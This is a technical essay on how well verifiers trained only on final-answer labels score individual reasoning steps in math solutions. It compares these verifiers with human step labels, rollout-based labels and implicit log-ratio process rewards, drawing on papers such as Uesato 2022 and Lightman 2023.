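# Outcome-trained verifiers as scorers of individual reasoning steps

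## What do final-answer labels, step scores and human step judgments each measure?

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out a series of steps, each a line or a paragraph long, and then stating an answer. The model that writes the solution is the solver, called the policy in reinforcement-learning papers. A second model, the verifier, scores the solution. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps up to some point.

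A verifier can learn from two kinds of label. An outcome label records whether a solution's final answer matches the known correct answer. A verifier trained only on these labels is an outcome-trained verifier, which most papers call an outcome reward model (ORM). Step labels mark each step as correct or incorrect. A model that scores every step is a process reward model (PRM). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes both models as functions. ORM(q, x) takes a problem q and a whole solution x and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. PRM takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a probability that the next step is correct.

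Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) overlap in practice, because researchers also get step scores from models trained only on final-answer labels. Such a model scores steps like a PRM but is trained like an ORM. What its step scores measure, and whether human judgments of the same steps measure the same thing, depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

### Why researchers want step labels, and what they cost

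Outcome labels take almost no effort to produce. Every answer in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, is an integer, so a program can grade a solution by comparing strings. But the grade does not locate the mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a problem of credit assignment, because a verifier trained on outcomes has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more "wrong" label gives the verifier very little information. A step label gives the position of the first mistake and marks the steps before it as correct.

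*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a second reason in terms of safety. A solver can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A check on final answers accepts that solution, and a student reading it would learn something false.

Human step judgments take the time of people who can do the mathematics. Uesato and colleagues screened 91 candidate annotators, admitted 21, and threw out the ratings of 4 of those. They ended up with 1,560 labelled solutions, all to grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues worked on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and collected more than a million step labels on about 100,000 solutions. They released the data as PRM800K, named for the roughly 800,000 labels they could use for training.

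Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed people with doctoral-level mathematics to label the 3,400 solutions in their *ProcessBench* test set. Three of them read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three people agreed. Step labels can instead be derived from final answers, but *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) states that such methods infer the quality of a step only indirectly.

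### Validity, success probability and advantage

Validity is a property of the mathematics. A step is valid if what it states is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Write z(t) = 1 if step t is valid and 0 if not. A prefix is sound only if every step in it is valid, so its soundness is the product

Z(t) = z(1) × z(2) × … × z(t).

No solver appears in this definition.

The success probability of a prefix is a fact about a particular solver:

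V(t) = P(final answer is correct | the solver continues from the prefix that ends at step t).

Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the value. V(0) is the solver's chance of success on the bare problem, and once the final answer is written, V equals the outcome label. V isn't directly observable, but one can estimate it by sampling N continuations from the prefix (Monte Carlo rollouts) and counting the number K that reach the right answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models K as a binomial draw with N trials and success chance V(t), so K/N is an unbiased estimate of V(t).

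The advantage of a step is the change in success probability that the step causes:

A(t) = V(t) − V(t−1).

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a useful reward for a step should measure the step's advantage. The advantages of all the steps in a finished solution sum to the outcome label minus V(0), because the intermediate terms cancel. Advantages therefore divide the credit or blame for one final answer among the steps, whereas validity labels don't have to add up to a fixed total.

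These quantities can easily differ. Lightman and colleagues show a correct solution to the problem "Simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°", which their solver got right 0.1% of the time. The solution begins by noting that 100° is not a special angle and recalling two standard identities. Those steps are valid, yet V is presumably still tiny after them, because the solver almost always goes wrong later. Uesato and colleagues give the reverse case, in which a nonsensical step does no harm. A solver counting the face masks used over two days correctly finds six a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer.

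V for the same prefix also changes when the solver changes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the model that samples them. *Rewarding Progress* deliberately measures advantage under a separate "prover" model instead of the solver being improved.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome verifier by copying each solution's outcome label onto all of its steps. A copied label is one random draw with success chance V(t), equal to 1 if that particular continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise. Over many solutions that share a prefix, the average copied label approaches V(t), and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the verifier predicts that average. The training target is therefore the probability of success under whichever solver wrote the training solutions. Whether a verifier of limited size learns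 to predict this probability is an empirical question. Uesato and colleagues found that their verifier's predictions were closer to human step labels than to the labels it was trained on.

### What the human annotators had to mark

Human step labels might seem to be the fixed point in all this, but the main datasets define them differently.

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the solver's solution, and had them mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was either an incorrect statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counts as correct, and the marked step and everything after it count as incorrect. The label on step t is therefore a judgment of the prefix, Z(t), not of step t alone.

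For PRM800K, annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. Their main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The stricter labelling instructions in their appendix require a neutral step to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and to contain only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative, which on a literal reading includes a correct step that does a long calculation all at once. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. In the second phase of collection, which produced about 95% of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no label.

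For each solution, the ProcessBench annotators gave the position of the earliest error, counting from 0, or −1 if they found none. Errors could be mathematical, logical or conceptual, and a step also counted as an error if it left out a crucial condition or justification. Zheng and colleagues stop at the earliest error because it can be debatable whether the steps after it are correct. For example, if a step finds x = 2 where the true value is 3, the algebra that follows may follow every rule but use the wrong number.

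A correct step with a hard-to-check computation could pass Uesato and colleagues' rule but fail the PRM800K instructions. In ProcessBench, it counts as an error only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. A sensible idea that leads nowhere is a major mistake under Uesato and colleagues' rule if the solver has to undo it, but it can be neutral in PRM800K and matches none of the error types listed in ProcessBench. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a different rubric, with the grades GOOD, OK and BAD. It accepts a logical approach that turns out to be the wrong direction, and it allows a step that corrects an earlier mistake to be GOOD.

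People applying the same rule also disagree, and where they disagree affects any comparison of verifiers with human labels. In Uesato and colleagues' training data, which came from problems the solver tended to get wrong, two annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. This is a slight overestimate, because the same data was also used to screen out unreliable annotators. On solutions with a right final answer, they agreed on whether the reasoning was sound 87% of the time, but most such solutions are sound, so annotators would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Human labels are least reliable on right answers with doubtful reasoning, where outcome labels don't help either. Such cases are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the right-answer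 solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

### One solution under every label

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A pen costs $3. Mara buys 14 pens and uses a $6 voucher. How much does she pay? The solver writes:

1. Before the voucher, the pens cost 14 × 3.
2. That is 10 × 3 plus 4 × 3.
3. 10 × 3 = 30 and 4 × 3 = 14, so the pens cost 44.
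4. Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, so the pens cost 42.

The last line subtracts the voucher and gives $36, which is correct. Step 3 contains a mistake, and step 4 corrects it. Suppose someone samples eight continuations after each of the four steps, and 6, 7, 3 and 7 of them, respectively, reach $36.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also samples eight continuations per step, and it defines two ways to turn K, the number that succeed, into a label. Hard estimation labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds (K ≥ 1) and 0 otherwise. Soft estimation labels it K/N, the fraction of continuations that succeed.

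| Step | Successful rollouts | Human label, first-major-mistake rule | Human label, PRM800K rule | Copied outcome label | Hard label | Soft label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | correct | positive | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | needs V(0) |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | correct | positive | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 3 (slip) | 3 of 8 | incorrect | negative | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.500 |
| 4 (repair) | 7 of 8 | incorrect | none | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.500 |

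The slip shows up in both human columns, the soft label and the advantage. It doesn't show up in the copied outcome label, because the final answer is right and so every step gets a 1. It doesn't show up in the hard label either, because a step gets a 1 if even one of its eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the true success probability after step 3 is 0.375, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.625⁸, about 98%, so sampling eight new continuations would almost always give the same label.

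The columns that caught the slip differ on step 4, which repairs it. The repair has the largest advantage in the table, but the first-major-mistake rule still counts it as incorrect because the prefix contains an error. A PRM800K annotator would have stopped reading before this step, while the VersaPRM rubric could grade it GOOD. I would not call any of these wrong, since they measure different things.

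The advantage of step 1 is missing because computing it requires rollouts from the bare problem. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels later steps by their progress relative to the previous step, but labels the first step positive if at least half of its rollouts succeed.

The columns that work have two limitations. With only eight samples, the standard error of the soft label at step 3 is about 0.17, and the +0.125 at step 2 could easily be nothing, since it is smaller than the sampling noise in the difference (about 0.19). The drop at step 3 also depends on the solver. If a model that notices its own arithmetic slips continues from the same prefix, and 7 of 8 continuations succeed after step 3 as well, the soft label stays at 0.875 and the advantage is zero, even though the step's arithmetic (4 × 3 = 14) is still wrong.

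### Three ways to test a step scorer

Step-level agreement is the most direct test. It turns each score into a yes or no, usually with a threshold, and compares it with the human label for that step. The usual measures are accuracy, precision (the share of steps the scorer passed that were correct), recall (the share of correct steps it passed) and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In a recent example, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation*, which concerns software tests, used 150 held-out examples with 450 step labels. People corrected 46 of the automatic labels, and the trained PRM matched the corrected set with 77.1% accuracy and an F1 of 79.7%. The annotators were checking existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, which probably brought the human labels closer to the automatic ones. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled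 steps are correct, so a scorer that passed every step would have 73.1% accuracy.

ProcessBench F1 tests whether a scorer finds the first error in a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) converts scores into predictions in a typical way, taking the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error and predicting that the solution is sound if there is no such step. Zheng and colleagues then compute accuracy separately on flawed solutions, where the predicted position must match exactly, and on sound solutions, where the scorer must flag no step. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, not of precision and recall.

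The PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, for instance, located the error in 32.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 91.7% of the sound ones:

F1 = 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9.

The ordinary average would be 62. The harmonic mean stays close to the weaker number, and a scorer that passes everything gets 0.

In the pen example, the soft labels with a threshold of 0.5 give the right position, while the hard and copied labels give −1 and so miss the error. The same threshold would do badly on the tan 100° problem, where a perfect estimate of V, the probability of success, would be near zero from the first step. A scorer that estimated V perfectly would therefore lose points on ProcessBench for flagging an error in a flawless solution.

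In best-of-N, the solver writes N solutions to a problem, the scorer selects the one it rates highest, and a program grades that solution's final answer. The result is the share of problems answered correctly, which doesn't depend on human step labels. A PRM must first combine its step scores into one score per solution. Wang and colleagues take the lowest step score, and Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores together. The choice seems to matter little. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, Lightman and colleagues' PRM scored between 77.4% and 78.2% on MATH whether they took the product or the minimum, and whether they counted neutral steps as good or bad.

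The same test can be run on an ORM without any step scores. A scorer that picks the pen solution gets full credit because the answer is $36, however it scored step 3. It would get no more credit for detecting the slip and picking a cleaner solution with the same answer. Zheng and colleagues add that the result can depend heavily on the model that generated the candidates, so best-of-N figures from different solvers are hard to compare.

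## How closely did the first outcome-trained verifiers match human step labels?

The outcome-trained verifiers of 2021 and 2022 output a score at every point in a solution, so they produced step scores without extra work. An ideal verifier of this kind would score an unfinished solution by the probability that it leads to a correct final answer. Real verifiers only approximate this probability, so their scores must be compared with human labels to see how they behave in practice.

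### What a final answer teaches about an unfinished solution

Take one prefix, and suppose that many of the solver's training solutions pass through it. A fraction p of them go on to reach the right answer. Each solution gives the prefix its own outcome label, so the verifier gets the same input with the label 1 in a fraction p of cases and with the label 0 in the rest. If the verifier outputs r, its average cross-entropy loss on this prefix is

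L(r) = −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r).

The derivative, −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, and the second derivative is always positive, so the loss is lowest when the verifier outputs p. With enough samples, p approaches V(t) for the solver that generated the data. The formula has no term for whether the steps are valid.

Expected squared error, p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², is also smallest at r = p. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and trained verifiers for it with squared error. Switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect on their results.

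Real training data is much sparser than this. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem. All 100 start from the same problem, but after a few steps most prefixes probably occur only once. The observed p for such a prefix is 0 or 1, and a large enough network could memorise it. The output comes close to V(t) only if the network treats similar prefixes alike and so averages over them. This averaging is also how something like step validity can affect the scores, since many prefixes contain arithmetic slips and those slips predict failure.

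A verifier trained only at the last token is different. Its loss contains no term for any prefix, so two such verifiers could give identical scores to every complete solution and opposite scores to every unfinished one, and their training losses would be equal. One can still read a number off the network after step 3, but nothing in training determined what that number means. (Log-ratio verifiers also learn from whole solutions only, but their formula divides the total score among the tokens.)

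### Cobbe and colleagues' every-token verifier

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K for two epochs, sampled 100 solutions per training problem from it, and labelled each solution by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on the labelled solutions for one epoch. The verifier was a language model with a small extra output that gave a score after each token of the solution. At test time, it scored 100 new solutions and picked the one it scored highest. With 6-billion-parameter models, this method slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver.

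They called the every-token version a "token-level value function" and compared it with a verifier that scored only the complete solution. The every-token verifier improved more slowly at first but ended up ahead, and it kept improving late in training, after the other had begun to overfit. They suggest that predicting at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising the right answer. But when they added 20% dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, the complete-solution verifier reached a similar level, so the gain may have come mostly from regularisation. The comparison counts solved problems, so it can't show whether the scores in the middle of a solution were any good.

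The evidence on this question is five hand-picked solutions that Cobbe and colleagues coloured token by token according to the verifier's score. In a correct solution, the score starts out uncertain and then climbs, as V does. They attribute this to the large share of wrong solutions in the training data. In another solution, the score drifts down, then collapses when the text gives the total of a purchase as $64 instead of $88. A third solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and gets a low score, which contradicts its outcome label but probably matches what a human would have marked. But the verifier also rejected a correct solution and accepted one whose second step subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel.

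Some of their other results suggest that the verifier checks solutions fairly shallowly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and they infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". Ranking more than 400 candidates per problem made results worse, which they attribute to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

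### The 2022 comparison with human labels

Uesato and colleagues worked on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model and sampled 96 solutions per problem. They trained a verifier to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, using the solution's outcome label as the label for every step. They compared its outputs with human labels on a validation set of 162 solutions (913 steps). Two annotators labeled the steps, and the researchers settled disagreements themselves.

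Averaged over all steps, the verifier agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on 77% of the time.

The gap is easy to overread. Wherever the human label and the outcome label coincide, the verifier matches both or neither. The whole difference therefore comes from the contested steps, where the two labels differ and the verifier must match exactly one of them. Let D be the contested share of steps and h the fraction of contested steps on which the verifier matches the human. Then

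D(2h − 1) = 0.85 − 0.77 = 0.08.

The same two figures imply that D is at most 0.38, since otherwise the verifier would need more than 100% accuracy on the uncontested steps. h is 0.70 if D is 0.2, and about 0.63 if D is 0.3. So unless contested steps were rare, the verifier matched the human label on roughly two-thirds of them and the outcome label on the rest.

An ideal estimate of V can also produce a gap like this without any special skill at judging steps. An outcome label on an early step depends partly on mistakes the solver hasn't made yet, which no verifier can predict, while the human label depends only on the steps written so far. For example, suppose an invented solver writes three steps, makes a mistake at each with a fixed probability, and never recovers from one. A verifier that computes V exactly passes a step if V is at least 0.5.

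| Chance of a mistake per step | V after sound step 1, 2, 3 | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 | 100% | 92% |
| 40% | 0.36, 0.60, 1.00 | 80% | 88% |

With the careful solver, V falls below 0.5 exactly when a mistake occurs, so the thresholded scores match the human labels. With the careless solver, the verifier rejects every first step, even the correct ones, because the solver will probably go wrong later. This reverses the order of the two agreement figures. A perfect outcome-trained verifier can therefore have the higher or the lower figure, depending on how good the solver is and how many steps remain.

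The comparison therefore depends on which row the 2022 validation set resembles. For their training labels, Uesato and colleagues annotated three solutions to each problem that the solver's majority vote got wrong, and they describe the validation procedure as the same apart from the extra checking. The counts are consistent with this, since three solutions for each of 54 problems makes 162, and the solver's majority-vote error rate on the test set, about 22%, would give about 57 wrong answers on the 256 problems held out for validation. When the majority vote is wrong, the correct answer can't have more than half of the samples, so V(0) is below 0.5 or very near it.

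An exact estimate of V would therefore have marked many sound opening steps in this set as wrong, as in the second row of the table, and would probably have agreed more with the outcome labels. The real verifier agreed more with the human labels. The most likely reason is that it didn't detect that these were problems its solver tends to fail, so it scored their opening steps about as it would on an ordinary problem. Its errors in estimating V would then have brought it closer to the human labels. This explanation is an inference from the sampling procedure, and Uesato and colleagues do not make it.

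Base rates could also inflate the 85% agreement. A verifier that gave every step the same label would reach 85% only if humans had given that label to 85% of the steps, which is unlikely when many of the solutions start well and then go wrong. But some of the agreement is still due to chance. If the humans and the verifier each passed 60% of the steps, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.69. If each passed 80%, kappa would be 0.53. Either value means the agreement is better than chance but imperfect. The 913 steps also come from only 162 solutions, and labels within a solution are strongly correlated, so the 85% is more uncertain than it would be with 913 independent steps.

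Measured agreement also depends on the threshold, not only on the verifier's scores. If a correct first step scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 counts it as a full error, while a threshold of 0.3 would count it as a success.

The final step gives a cleaner test, because an ideal verifier would always match the outcome label there. The human label can differ from the outcome label only when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, since Uesato and colleagues' rule doesn't count a solution with a wrong answer as wholly correct. In an appendix, they report the same pattern for the final step, with slightly higher agreement throughout. The verifier's outputs were again closer to the human labels than to the outcome labels. They conclude that the verifier leans towards predicting whether the whole solution is correct, not just whether its answer is.

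Uncertainty about how a solution will turn out can't explain that result, but the result depends on the few solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. If a third of the 162 solutions reached the right answer, and flawed reasoning was as common among them as among the solver's right answers on the test set (11.4%), there would be only about six such solutions. The real number may be higher, because these were hard problems, but it can't be large.

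### Right answers with wrong steps

Better evidence comes from trace error, which Uesato and colleagues define as the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Two annotators read 200 correct-answer solutions from each system. The main figure is the average of the two annotators' trace error rates. The range runs from the share of solutions in which both annotators found an error to the share in which at least one did.

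The systems differ in how the solver learns and how they choose the final solution. The fine-tuned solver imitates the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The few-shot solver starts from five worked examples in its prompt and then trains on its own solutions. In "answer training" it learns from the samples that reached the right answer, and in "verifier training" it learns from whichever of 96 samples the outcome-trained verifier scored highest.

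| Solver | Choice among 96 samples | Trace error | Both annotators | Either annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned | outcome-trained verifier | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned | verifier trained on human step labels | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Few-shot, answer training | majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Few-shot, answer training | outcome-trained verifier | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
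| Few-shot, verifier training | outcome-trained verifier | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |

Reranking the fine-tuned solver's samples with the verifier cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The measurement includes only solutions with the right answer, so a scorer that checked only the final answer could not do this. Majority voting picks a random sample among those with the winning answer, while the verifier picks its highest-scoring sample among them. The error range fell from 4.8–18.0% to 0.6–8.3%. The two ranges overlap, but both ends fell, so the improvement doesn't depend on how strictly errors are defined.

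The second comparison provides weaker evidence. When the few-shot solver trained against the verifier instead of the answer, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, which Uesato and colleagues take as a sign that the verifier passed on something close to step-by-step feedback. But the share of solutions that both annotators marked as flawed went from 2.1% to 2.6%, a difference of about one solution in 200. All of the improvement was in solutions on which the annotators disagreed. Some of those contain real errors that one annotator missed, while others were flagged over presentation. Of the five flagged solutions that Uesato and colleagues print, one was marked wrong only because of a blank line before the answer, and they say they would have passed it. Verifier training clearly made the reasoning look cleaner, but there is only weak evidence that it made clear mistakes rarer.

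The verifier for the fine-tuned solver learned from more than final answers, because its training started from the parameters of the solver, which had already trained on human-written solutions with every step spelled out. The few-shot experiments are a cleaner test of learning from final answers alone, since the verifier there started from the pretrained model and the pipeline used none of GSM8K's written solutions beyond the five examples. One simple explanation for the close match between the two verifiers in the table (4.4% and 3.5%) is that the verifier with human step labels started from the outcome-trained verifier's parameters and then trained on only 1,560 solutions at a low learning rate.

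The step-trained and outcome-trained verifiers did perform differently in one preliminary experiment, where Uesato and colleagues used each verifier to choose the best of several candidate steps at every point, instead of the best complete solution. Final-answer error rose by about one percentage point with the step-trained verifier and about three with the outcome-trained one. After looking at the failures, they attribute the increases mostly to a lack of variety among the candidate steps. That explains why both verifiers did worse, but not obviously why the outcome-trained one had the larger increase. They warn that they checked this result less carefully than the main ones.

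### Is it easier to recognise a sound step than to compute the answer?

Uesato and colleagues explain the 85% by saying that a verifier can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than it can learn to work out the final answer internally and compare it with the solution's answer. The trace-error results, the last-step check, and Cobbe and colleagues' example of a right answer that got a low score all fit this explanation. Another explanation fits nearly as well. A verifier that gave higher scores to tidy, typical solutions would also lower trace error without checking any step, because untidy solutions contain more mistakes.

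They caution that in grade-school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so by the end of a solution "all steps correct" and "answer correct" are nearly the same label, and a verifier that learns one has nearly learned the other. Where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, outcome labels teach the verifier to accept it. They expect the two labels to differ more outside mathematics, for instance where manipulating a user raises that user's satisfaction rating. The labels can also differ within mathematics, since ProcessBench annotators found errors in about half of the right-answer solutions to Olympiad-level problems.

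In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tested outcome-trained verifiers on individual steps with smaller models, Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to find the first mistake in a draft so that a second model could rewrite the solution from there. They argue that the verifier is too pessimistic in the middle of a solution because its output estimates V for its solver. If the solver nearly always fails at division, the verifier gives a division problem a low score before the solver has written anything, much as with the tan 100° problem.

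They compared this verifier with one trained on hard rollout labels from eight continuations per step. These labels depend much less on how often the solver fails. The test labels came from the same procedure, and 45–55% of them were positive.

| Step accuracy | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 74% | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| Outcome-trained, balanced per question | 73% | 74% | 77% | 83% |
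| Rollout-trained | 79% | 81% | 78% | 87% |

On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems that mostly need at most three steps, the rollout labels helped by only one or two points, compared with five to eight on GSM8K. We would expect this from the invented solver example, since a stronger solver and a shorter solution both push V towards 1 on sound prefixes. It isn't a controlled test, because the problems, the solvers and the length of the solutions all differ. Havrilla and colleagues rely on the solver's strength to explain the pattern. Their 13B solver reached about 70% on SVAMP, compared with 58% for the 7B one, and the outcome-trained verifier improved by eight points. On GSM8K the larger solver gained only about five points, and the verifier didn't improve at all.

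For the second row of the table, Havrilla and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that each question had as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. If a question has success probability V(0), balancing multiplies the odds of success at every prefix by (1 − V(0))/V(0), so an ideal verifier outputs 0.5 exactly when the prefix's success probability V(t) equals V(0). A threshold of 0.5 then separates prefixes where the solver's chance of success has fallen since the start from those where it has not. Step accuracy barely changed, even though this seems like a much better rule for catching mistakes and the balanced verifier did give roughly 50% to every question at the start. A badly placed threshold was therefore not the main problem, at least for these small models.

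These figures are not directly comparable with the better-looking 85% from 2022, because the 2022 verifier was much larger, its reference labels came from people, and its two classes were not necessarily balanced. Havrilla and colleagues checked their automatic labels by hand on 64 solutions and found 94% agreement over 257 steps, so the labels are good but contain some errors. The rollout-trained verifier also has an advantage, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. Havrilla and colleagues describe the 2022 finding as a qualitative remark, which understates the agreement figures, but they are right that it covers only one dataset and one model size.

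Their results on complete solutions count against the idea that an outcome-trained verifier mainly checks steps. It predicted whether final answers were correct better than the rollout-trained one did (82% and 85% on GSM8K, against 79% and 80%), despite being worse at judging steps. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that it exploits statistical regularities, such as the solver's weakness at division, which help predict the outcome but obscure where the mistake is. The 7B verifier was also too pessimistic about complete solutions, rejecting 42% of the correct ones on GSM8K's training problems. A verifier trained on one solver's samples scored 0.64 on that solver's test solutions but only 0.51 on those of an earlier version.

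The choice of verifier made a modest practical difference. The second model repaired 26.2% of the 13B solver's wrong GSM8K drafts when the outcome-trained verifier picked where to start rewriting, and 28.3% when the rollout-trained verifier did.

### Harder problems and more step labels

On GSM8K, outcome and process supervision led to nearly the same final-answer accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues reranked the fine-tuned solver's samples, final-answer error was 14.8% with the outcome-trained verifier and 14.1% with the one trained on human step labels. Lightman and colleagues made the same comparison on MATH with far more step labels, and process supervision did clearly better. On a representative set of test problems, their outcome-trained verifier solved 72.4% and the step-trained one 78.2%, while majority voting without a verifier solved 69.6%. *AI capabilities can be significantly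 improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which surveys ways to improve a model after its main training, reports a gain of about 8% from process supervision, which is the relative gain and equals 5.8 percentage points.

Lightman and colleagues point out that the two verifiers were trained on different data. The outcome-trained one used 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem, a set separate from PRM800K and about ten times larger. The step-trained one used solutions that active learning had selected for labelling, mostly ones that an earlier verifier rated highly although their answers were wrong. Automatic grading also rewards right answers reached by luck, which could be counted against outcome supervision in general or only against this way of grading.

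They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the verifiers trained on the same solutions, with labels from their large step-trained verifier instead of human annotators. Verifiers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. This design removes the difference in data but relies on labels from a step-trained model.

Lightman and colleagues don't think the 2022 result contradicts theirs. They point to the amount of step supervision. The 2022 study had only 1,560 labelled solutions, and their own curves show that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, and their solver was stronger than the 2022 one. The shared starting parameters in 2022 probably narrowed the difference further.

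None of this measures whether an outcome-trained verifier's step scores match human judgment on MATH. Lightman and colleagues used only their outcome-trained verifier's score at the final token and evaluated it by problems solved. The invented solver gives some reason to expect a worse match on MATH than on GSM8K, since MATH problems are harder and their solutions longer.

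## How can a ratio of two language models score every step?

Training a verifier only on complete solutions does not determine its scores for unfinished ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the verifier's extra scoring output with the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token. A solution scores well if training on outcome labels has made the model more likely to write it, and the same comparison works on any prefix.

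### The construction

The verifier consists of two language models. The reference model R stays fixed. The trained model P starts as a copy of R and learns from outcome labels. R(y) and P(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to a whole solution y, given the problem. The solution's score is

S(y) = β ln [P(y) / R(y)],

where β is a positive constant that Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. A score of 0 means that training left the solution's probability unchanged, and a positive score means that training raised it.

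Any loss that needs one score per solution can train P. In the simplest version, a sigmoid σ maps S(y) to a value between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss compares σ(S(y)) with the outcome label. Individual steps don't appear in this loss.

The step scores exist because a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Stopping the sum at the end of step t gives the prefix score

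Q(t) = β ln [P(steps 1 to t) / R(steps 1 to t)].

The score of step t is Q(t) − Q(t−1), the part of the sum that comes from that step's tokens. Yuan and colleagues call it an implicit process reward and intend it as an estimate of the step's advantage. Q(0) is 0 for every problem, easy or hard, so the step scores of a finished solution add up to S(y).

### Why the prefix score is an average over endings

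Yuan and colleagues' first proposition connects the prefix score to the scores of all the solutions that could grow out of that prefix. Let x be a prefix and c a continuation that completes it. Since P(xc) = P(x) × P(c | x), and likewise for R,

exp(S(xc)/β) = [P(x)/R(x)] × [P(c | x)/R(c | x)].

Now average this over the continuations that the reference model would write, by multiplying by R(c | x) and summing over c. The R(c | x) terms cancel, and what remains is P(x)/R(x) times the sum of P(c | x). That sum is 1, because the trained model has to write some continuation. Taking β ln of both sides gives

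Q(x) = β ln E[exp(S(xc)/β)],

where E is the average over the reference model's continuations. Yuan and colleagues prove the same identity by induction, working backwards from the last token.

In a small example with β = 1, the reference model gives a prefix a probability of 0.4 and each of its two possible endings 0.5. The trained model gives the prefix 0.6 and the endings 0.8 and 0.2.

| Text | Reference | Trained | Ratio | Score |
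|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Prefix and ending A | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Prefix and ending B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.6 | −0.51 |

The two finished solutions have ratios of 2.4 and 0.6. Their average is 1.5, the prefix's own ratio, and ln 1.5 is 0.41. The last step scores +0.47 if the solver writes ending A and −0.92 if it writes ending B.

The ordinary mean of the two solution scores is 0.18, and the maximum is 0.88. The prefix score lies between them, and the second proposition states that it always does. Yuan and colleagues identify the mean with soft estimation and the maximum with hard estimation, the two ways of labelling a step from sampled continuations.

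### What the propositions prove

The proof of the first proposition uses no outcome label. It requires only that each model's probabilities add up to one and that the reference model give some probability to everything the trained model can write. The identity therefore holds for any two language models that meet these conditions, trained or not. If P were a model fine-tuned to write solutions in rhyme, S(y) would measure how much that fine-tuning favoured solution y, and Q(t) would be the exponential average of S(y) over the possible endings. The proposition would still hold, but the step scores would have nothing to do with mathematics.

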